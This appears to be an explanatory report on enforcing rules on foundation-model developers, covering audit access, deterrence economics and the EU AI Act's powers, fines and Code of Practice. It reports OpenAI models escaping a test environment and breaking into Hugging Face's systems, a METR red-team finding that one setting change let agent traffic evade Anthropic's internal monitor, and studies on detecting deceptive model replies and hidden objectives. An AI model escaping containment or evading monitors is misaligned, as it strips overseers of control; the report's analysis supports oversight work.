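# Enforcing Rules on Foundation Models: Audits, Self-Assessment and Penalties

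## What it takes to enforce a rule on a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that can handle many kinds of tasks and that other companies build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The company that trains and releases such a model is its developer. EU law calls the model a "general-purpose AI model" and the developer its "provider". For several years, developers decided for themselves how to test their models and when a model was fit for release. Since 2025, several governments have placed legal duties on developers, and since 2026 some of those governments can also punish a breach.

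An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write code that exploits a software flaw. In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own model, judges the risk and states that it complies with the rules. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. An audit may include evaluations, but a laboratory that only measures a model's hacking skill and publishes the score has not audited the developer, because it has not checked the developer against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside scrutiny of leading developers up to December 2025 and found mostly tests of this kind, with much less attention to how the companies manage risk.

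A sanction is a measure an authority imposes on a developer that breaks a rule. It may be a civil penalty (a sum the developer pays to the state, without a criminal conviction), an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or market withdrawal (an order to stop offering the model in a jurisdiction).

### The four steps

Enforcement requires a duty, evidence about conduct, a finding by someone with authority, and a consequence, in that order. For example, a law might give developers a duty to test each new model, before release, for the help it could give someone making a biological weapon. The evidence would be dated test records, computer logs and statements from staff. A regulator or court would then have to find that the developer never ran the tests, or that they fell short of what the law requires. A sanction could follow only after that finding.

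In a self-assessment, the developer supplies the evidence about its own compliance. If the law requires only the developer's own statement, the developer's judgement also replaces the finding, at least until an authority reopens the matter. A third-party audit provides evidence from someone other than the developer, and it requires a duty precise enough to check conduct against. The auditor's conclusion resembles a finding, but it binds nobody unless a law gives it some effect or a regulator acts on it.

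Many countries have only some of the steps in place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which have no enforcement powers. One of the five, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests models for the government and can produce evidence, but it cannot issue a finding or a penalty based on it. The survey also counts 39 absolute prohibitions, and 27 of them specify no way to detect a breach.

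### Why evidence is the hard step

An inspector who suspects a factory of polluting a river can take a sample downstream, but almost all the evidence of how an AI developer behaved is on the developer's own computers. This includes the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour), the logs of its use, and the results of internal tests. The developer knows the most about the model and also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues describe the conflict inside such a company, which wants to release its product quickly but must also decide whether it is too risky to release. They point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

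The model being audited also keeps changing. A developer can alter its behaviour without retraining it, by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting it to a new tool, so an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Developers also run many versions at once, some of them only in-house and with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor can assess the public version correctly and still miss a dangerous internal one.

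A shortage of people able to examine the models also makes enforcement harder. Most outside evaluators in the 2025 survey had the same access as ordinary customers, and the few with more depended on the developer's goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers can run public benchmarks and try familiar techniques, but they can seldom design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons.

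### What each level of access can reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into the levels that most later work uses.

| Level | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the model's answers | That a failure exists, once some input triggers it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities or the activity of inner layers | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, and some behaviours that queries miss |
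| White-box | Weights, all inner states, and the ability to retrain the model | Abilities that safety training has masked, and where in the model a fault lies |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | What the developer knew, did and decided |

Querying a model cannot rule out harmful answers, because the model accepts a practically endless range of inputs and an auditor can test only a finite number. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions and leave the flaw in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) nonetheless defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice, whatever its inner design. That argument holds if the auditor queries the same model that customers use and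 the developer passes on its answers unaltered.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can detect a developer who alters the model's answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) and simulated a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They then trained a detector to spot the swaps, giving it varying levels of access to the model, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access to only the final answers, the detector scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each answer and to the inner layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. A developer can easily swap an answer but would find it much harder to fake every intermediate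 step that leads to it.

The same experiments gave nearly the opposite result when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, which requires only averages of the classifier's outputs. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while access to inner layers cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the rule. Queries may be enough for a rule against discriminatory outcomes, if the auditor can make plenty of them and the developer is honest.

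Access to a model's inner states also does not make its lies reliably detectable. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise false replies from four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters that had been told to deceive. A detector that saw one inner layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers. But when detectors with full access and all the data were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds more access lowered the score. The lies came from benchmarks, and the paper's other two tasks used toy models, so the exact figures will not carry over to a real audit. The broader pattern has some support from an auditing game that the paper also cites, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found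 it, but a team restricted to queries did not.

Yet many legal duties concern the developer's conduct more than the model's behaviour, such as whether the company ran a test before release or followed its own published policy. An auditor can't check this by querying the model or examining its weights, and needs access to the company's records and people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what an auditor with such access can find. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that much less of it was likely to be reviewed. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

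Investigators who work on site at a developer may still have limited access. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They had this access only because OpenAI consented. A regulator may be able to compel such access through an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers backed by fines for failing to respond or responding falsely.

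Developers have real reasons to resist giving auditors more access. An outsider who sees word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and leaked details of its safeguards would help an attacker. Casper and colleagues propose ways to limit these risks, such as software that lets auditors run white-box methods remotely without copying the weights, or secure rooms on the developer's premises, and they cite the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Money looks like a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of a few weeks or months, mostly through queries, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one lasting several months, with grey-box access and staff interviews, would cost $1 million or more, though they call the estimates very uncertain. Neither audit would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive the auditor.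 To do that, they envisage continuous access costing several million dollars a year and using some tools that do not exist yet.

### When a fine deters

If an authority does obtain the evidence and makes a finding, the consequence still has to be large enough to matter. The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, breaking a rule is a choice like any other: a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about its average profit the sum is short. Let G be the gain from the breach, F the fine, and p the chance that the authorities catch the firm and fine it. The breach brings in G and costs F with probability p, so on average it is worth G − p × F more than compliance. The fine therefore deters when

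p × F > G.

For example, a hypothetical firm with an annual turnover of 20 billion (in any currency) would gain 200 million by releasing a model without the required tests, perhaps because it would reach customers before a rival. A fine of 1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 600 million, which is 3 percent of turnover and the EU's ceiling, would deter it only if it put its chance of paying above one in three. With a fine of 2 billion, that chance would only need to be above one in ten.

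In this condition, p is the probability that someone gathers the evidence, an authority finds a breach, and the fine survives in court. If each of these steps has an even chance of succeeding once the one before it has succeeded, p is one in eight. A fine of 600 million then costs the firm 75 million on average, so the breach is still profitable.

Becker concluded that if only the product of p and F matters, the state should spend less on inspectors and raise the fine, since inspectors cost money and a fine only transfers it. In practice, statutes cap the fine, and the fine a firm expects may be well below the cap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that even a good system of governance only reduces risk, so regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. If the usual fine were a quarter of 600 million, the invented firm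 would come out 50 million ahead even if the regulator caught it every time. Where the cap is high enough to deter firms at all, most further improvement has to come from raising p, which requires better evidence. Becker also noted that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in punishment, and he cited estimates for seven American felonies that fitted this pattern. It is not known whether managers of AI companies respond in the same way.

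### What the condition leaves out

A firm that authorities catch may lose customers as well as money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this reputational loss, L, to the fine, so that a firm complies when the cost of compliance is below p × (F + L). In its example, a company handling personal data faces a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. A chance of about 3 percent of being caught is enough to make that company comply, and the paper concludes that a regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The invented firm has far more to gain relative to the fine. With a fine of 600 million and a reputational loss of 400 million, p would still have to exceed 20 percent for it to comply. A leak or a news story can also damage a firm's reputation without any finding against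 it.

An injunction works differently because it can take away the gain. If a court halts the release in its first week, the hypothetical firm may never collect most of its 200 million, whatever the fine. But the order has to come early. A year later, the firm already has its lead over the rival, and the cost of withdrawing the model depends on how much the firm still earns from it.

The formula also assumes the firm decides like one person weighing the odds. In a company, shareholders bear the fine, while the executive who skipped the tests may already have collected a bonus. Personal liability, meaning a penalty on that executive, changes the incentives of the person making the choice. It does less to prevent violations by a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its tests were adequate.

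The condition compares the fine only with the gain, not with the harm. In his fuller analysis, Becker includes harm and looks for the number of offences that minimises the total cost to society, including policing and punishment. That number need not be zero, which is tolerable for parking offences. But if the untested model contributed to a disaster costing 500 billion, 25 times the invented firm's turnover, no court could collect that sum from the firm. Once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt the firm, increasing it would not deter the firm further. For harms of that size, an authority needs the evidence before the model is released, while it can still stop the release.

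## The EU AI Act: the Commission's powers and fines

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. A single authority, the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces its rules on foundation models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself and decide whether the developer has broken the law. It can then fine the developer or tell it to withdraw the model. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, does the day-to-day work.

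### Duties and dates

Article 53 sets the duties for every general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the most capable category. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack.

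The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, describes some smaller duties that help the AI Office find the companies it supervises. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of these duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

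The Act applies to a provider only if it places its model on the EU market, regardless of where it has its headquarters. The Institute thinks this probably includes a model sold only abroad that another company builds into a product for Europe, but no decision has confirmed this. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches when a developer's agents cause harm, as in the cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

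The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In December 2026, a developer may have a new model under full supervision and an older one with eight months left to comply. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises companies to work out which date applies to each of their models and to record why.

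During the year without enforcement powers, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an online answer to companies, the European Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". It expects to continue them, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

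### Who can prompt an investigation

*Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on foundation models. National authorities can ask it to act when they need help with their own tasks, but they cannot fine a developer for breaking Article 53 or 55. Member states do enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, the products built on models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 member states. Developers of foundation models cannot benefit from that delay, because the Commission enforces the rules on their models.

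Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply. If a company has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the Office focuses on whether it keeps to the Code. Downstream providers can also complain about a developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to give reasons and, if possible, documents. These companies receive some of the developer's documentation and know the model better than an ordinary customer, so they are well placed to notice a breach, but they depend on the developer they would be accusing. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones through this channel. People who work for or with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool that allows anonymity.

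Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before its own enforcement powers began. The Commission's list of members includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, first author of the survey of outside scrutiny described earlier. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

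*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which the European Commission adopted in March 2025, sets the panel's rules. An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office can first ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can also close the alert without doing anything. The panel itself cannot make a developer answer questions. If an expert working on one of the panel's tasks needs a developer's documents, a third of the members must agree before the expert can ask the office to request them, and the office can refuse.

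### Information, evaluation and withdrawal

Formal enforcement usually starts with an information request. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

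*Article 92*, from the same European Commission text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The first is to check compliance, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. A developer that answers questions fully can therefore avoid an evaluation in a dispute about, for example, its documentation. The second is to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the panel. This does not require an earlier information request, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

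*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's text, lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 is the duty to appoint a representative);
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

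The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards. It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without taking these steps. The Act uses the word "request" even for withdrawing a model, but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request.

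Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement can introduce a safeguard years before a contested case would end, but it leaves open whether the developer broke the law, so other developers learn less about what the law requires. Christoph worries that accepting vague assurances would teach developers that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

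### What an evaluator may see

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which software sends queries to the model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, and may include every level of access that the developer's employees have. In the terms of the earlier table, this is white-box access and part of what auditors call outside-the-box access.

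Under the regulation, the Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes for evaluators' access. Otherwise, a developer could grant access but make the connection so slow that evaluators could run only a few hundred queries. The developer must remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can require the developer to disable logging of how the evaluators use the model, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions. Without those logs, it is harder for the developer to notice if someone has hijacked an evaluator's account and is copying the weights. The regulation allows such a requirement only as far as it is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

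These powers are much stronger than those outside evaluators have had so far, but they don't settle every question of evidence. The detector that Goyal and colleagues built didn't reliably spot swapped answers, even with access to inner layers. Articles 91 to 93 also don't let the Commission enter a developer's offices or question its staff in person. To learn whether a manager cut a test short, the Commission has to ask the company in writing and compare the reply with documents, the panel's knowledge or a whistleblower's account.

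The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them from a standing list or the scientific panel, or hire them through a procurement procedure. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

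A strict ban on experts with ties to developers would have left few candidates, because most organisations that know how to test the strongest models learned by working with the companies that make them, and some accepted money from those companies. A developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. Experts must also have security procedures good enough to protect business secrets, which may exclude small academic groups.

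### Interim orders, replies and time limits

Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has finished an investigation or even formally opened proceedings. The Commission must see an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Like an early injunction, an order in the week of release could take away most of the gain from a breach.

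This power seems to have a weaker legal basis than the others. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. The Commission based the implementing regulation on its authority to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. If an interim order stopped a product launch, the developer would have a strong reason to argue in court that the Commission had given itself a new power, and it is unclear who would win.

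Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for more time if it gives good reasons. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. Twenty-one days is little time for a dispute about how a company tested a complex model, but by then the developer will often have been answering the Commission's questions for months.

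After the developer receives the findings, the Commission must give it every document they mention, with business secrets blacked out. The Commission also lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted file, which they may not show to the developer. This arrangement matters when the evidence comes from a rival or a downstream customer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers, and it does not disclose its own internal papers.

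The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. An information request, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. For example, if a developer gives a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine the developer. If the Commission sends another request about the matter in January 2031, the deadline moves to January 2036. Further requests cannot extend the deadline beyond 1 March 2037, ten years after the answer, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

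The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if the decision to close was based on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### How large a fine can be

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It gives four grounds:

- the provider broke the relevant provisions of the Act;
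- it failed to answer a request under Article 91, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it did not carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- it did not give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

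The invented firm in the previous section has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. That deters the firm only if p, the chance of having to pay, is above one third. To raise p just above that level, the Commission would need to succeed about 70 percent of the time at each of three steps: obtaining the evidence, making a finding and defending the fine in court. Having to prove intent or negligence makes the second step harder, especially against a developer whose tests many experts considered adequate at the time.

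A firm with a turnover of €300 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 5 percent of its turnover, because 3 percent would be only €9 million. The same fixed maximum applies to every firm with a turnover below €500 million. It would exceed the annual turnover of a start-up with €10 million in sales, though the Commission must keep every fine proportionate.

Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier, and all four grounds share the 3 percent ceiling. The mistake may come from Article 99, which covers AI systems and sets those figures for giving authorities misleading information. If the ceiling for refusal were 1 percent, the invented firm would risk €200 million by withholding evidence and €600 million if the evidence proved a serious breach, so a guilty firm would do better to refuse.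 Under the single ceiling, refusing does not lower the maximum fine, and a firm that both broke the rules and obstructed the inquiry might be fined on both grounds.

Article 99 also sets a higher ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, where a fine can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million. The invented firm could then be fined up to €1.4 billion, so a one-in-seven chance of paying that sum would cancel out a gain of €200 million. The EU set a much higher maximum for a banned use than for failing to test a model with systemic risk, although failing to test could do harm on a larger scale. Other EU digital laws also allow fines above 3 percent. Christoph cites 4 percent for data protection and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms.

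Another gap concerns developers that refuse to comply after a first fine. Regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which grow for every day a company holds out, but the sentence that grants the Commission's power to penalise developers mentions only fines. Article 101 does refer to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its time limits.

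Suppose the invented firm makes €1 billion a year in profit in Europe from a model that the Commission wants withdrawn. A single fine of €600 million is less than a year of that profit. The Commission could probably fine the firm again if it kept refusing, but it would have to make new findings and let the firm reply to them, and the firm could go to court each time. A daily penalty would avoid this, but a court may well decide that the Act does not provide for one.

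### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act a week before the Commission's powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products like medical devices, it postponed them to August 2028. It did not change the dates or powers for foundation models.

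The amendment expanded the AI Office's remit by giving it exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own foundation model, such as its own chatbot, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can inspect premises, impose fines and, this time explicitly, impose periodic penalties.

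The office may therefore be able to enter a developer's premises, a power that the rules on models do not give it. But it can use that power only to enforce the rules on AI systems, and many of those will not apply until the end of 2027 or later. The legislators also spelled out periodic penalties for systems but left the text on models unchanged, which weakens the argument that Article 101 implicitly includes such penalties.

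### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

According to figures a Commission official provided in July 2026, the AI Office had 145 employees in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts of the safety team differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

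The AI Office may hire more people in 2027 if the EU's budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts, mainly in the compliance and safety units. If every post were filled and nobody left, the two units would have about 112 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising foundation models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units. Both targets are judgements about how many people the job requires, and nobody has enforced such a law for long enough to test them.

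The terms of the new posts may be as much of a problem as their number. They are one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total, whereas the Omnibus calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Candidates must also be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass an entrance test. An engineer who can find a fault in a leading model can easily get a better offer from the company that made it. Other governments also compete for these people. Transformer found that at least two of the office's employees had moved to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.

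Transformer also put the office's budget at €46.5 million, about $55 million, in 2025. If the continuous scrutiny that Brundage and colleagues envisage cost $4 million a year per company, watching five developers would take $20 million, more than a third of that budget. The office has many other tasks, and the Omnibus has since added more. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people for its wider role, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

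Supporters of early action think the office can still do a lot by choosing its cases. Soares describes a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

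Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over the largest platforms in 2023. Its first cases led to no fines in the first year, but Christoph believes they made other platforms take the law more seriously. Christoph acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the Commission had more staff to enforce that law and could draw on long experience of competition cases.

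Politics may also lower the chance of a fine. Most of the leading developers are American, and when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the Commission fears trade retaliation, it may accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine, or impose a smaller fine. This reduces both p and F in the formula from the previous section.

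The office also needs to learn about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He called on the office to use its powers more actively.

Of these powers, requesting information takes a small office the least effort, because the developer does most of the work. It is also easier to prove that an answer was false or missing than to prove that a company's safety tests were inadequate, and the maximum fine is the same. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

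## The EU Code of Practice: developers assess their own models

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides a procedure in which the developer tests its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains the decision to the AI Office in writing.

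### From self-regulation to a code backed by law

In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models. Their joint paper instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that signing would be voluntary, but the rules would bind companies that signed. Agence Europe reported that developers would publish data sheets on their models, with intended uses and the results of bias studies. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

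The final Act kept the idea of a code but added duties that bind every developer. Following the Code is one way to show compliance. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of foundation models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models.

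### How a developer assesses its own model

The third chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts by requiring the developer to write a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next level of danger. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year, the developer must review the framework and record any failures to follow it.

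The developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try at least as hard as people who might misuse the model to draw out dangerous abilities. The risk estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

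The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it divides each compulsory risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, for example, a developer might define one tier as finding known flaws in software and the next as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model is in the lower tier, with a safety margin for faulty tests and later improvements, the developer may judge the risk acceptable and go ahead. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

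The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Each developer defines and justifies its own risk tiers, so two companies could follow the Code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The developer explains its decision in a model report, which must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The report contains the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. The developer can put the model on sale before the office has read or approved the report.

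If something goes wrong after release, the developer must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

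The developer can submit its analysis of the cause after the initial report, but no more than 60 days after it has resolved the incident. The deadline for the initial report depends on when the developer becomes aware of its model's role, so a company that monitors its model poorly will report late.

The Code also tries to separate the people who judge risk from the people who profit from a release. A developer can satisfy this part by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which focuses on the division of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest" there.

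### When outsiders must test the model

Besides running its own tests, a developer must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model before release. It can do without them in two cases:

- "the model is a similarly safe or safer model";
- it "fail[s] to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts".

To use the first exception, the developer compares the new model with an older one that counts as safe. The older model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, or raise materially different risk scenarios. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could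 pass, but a new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor should not. The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it in the model report.

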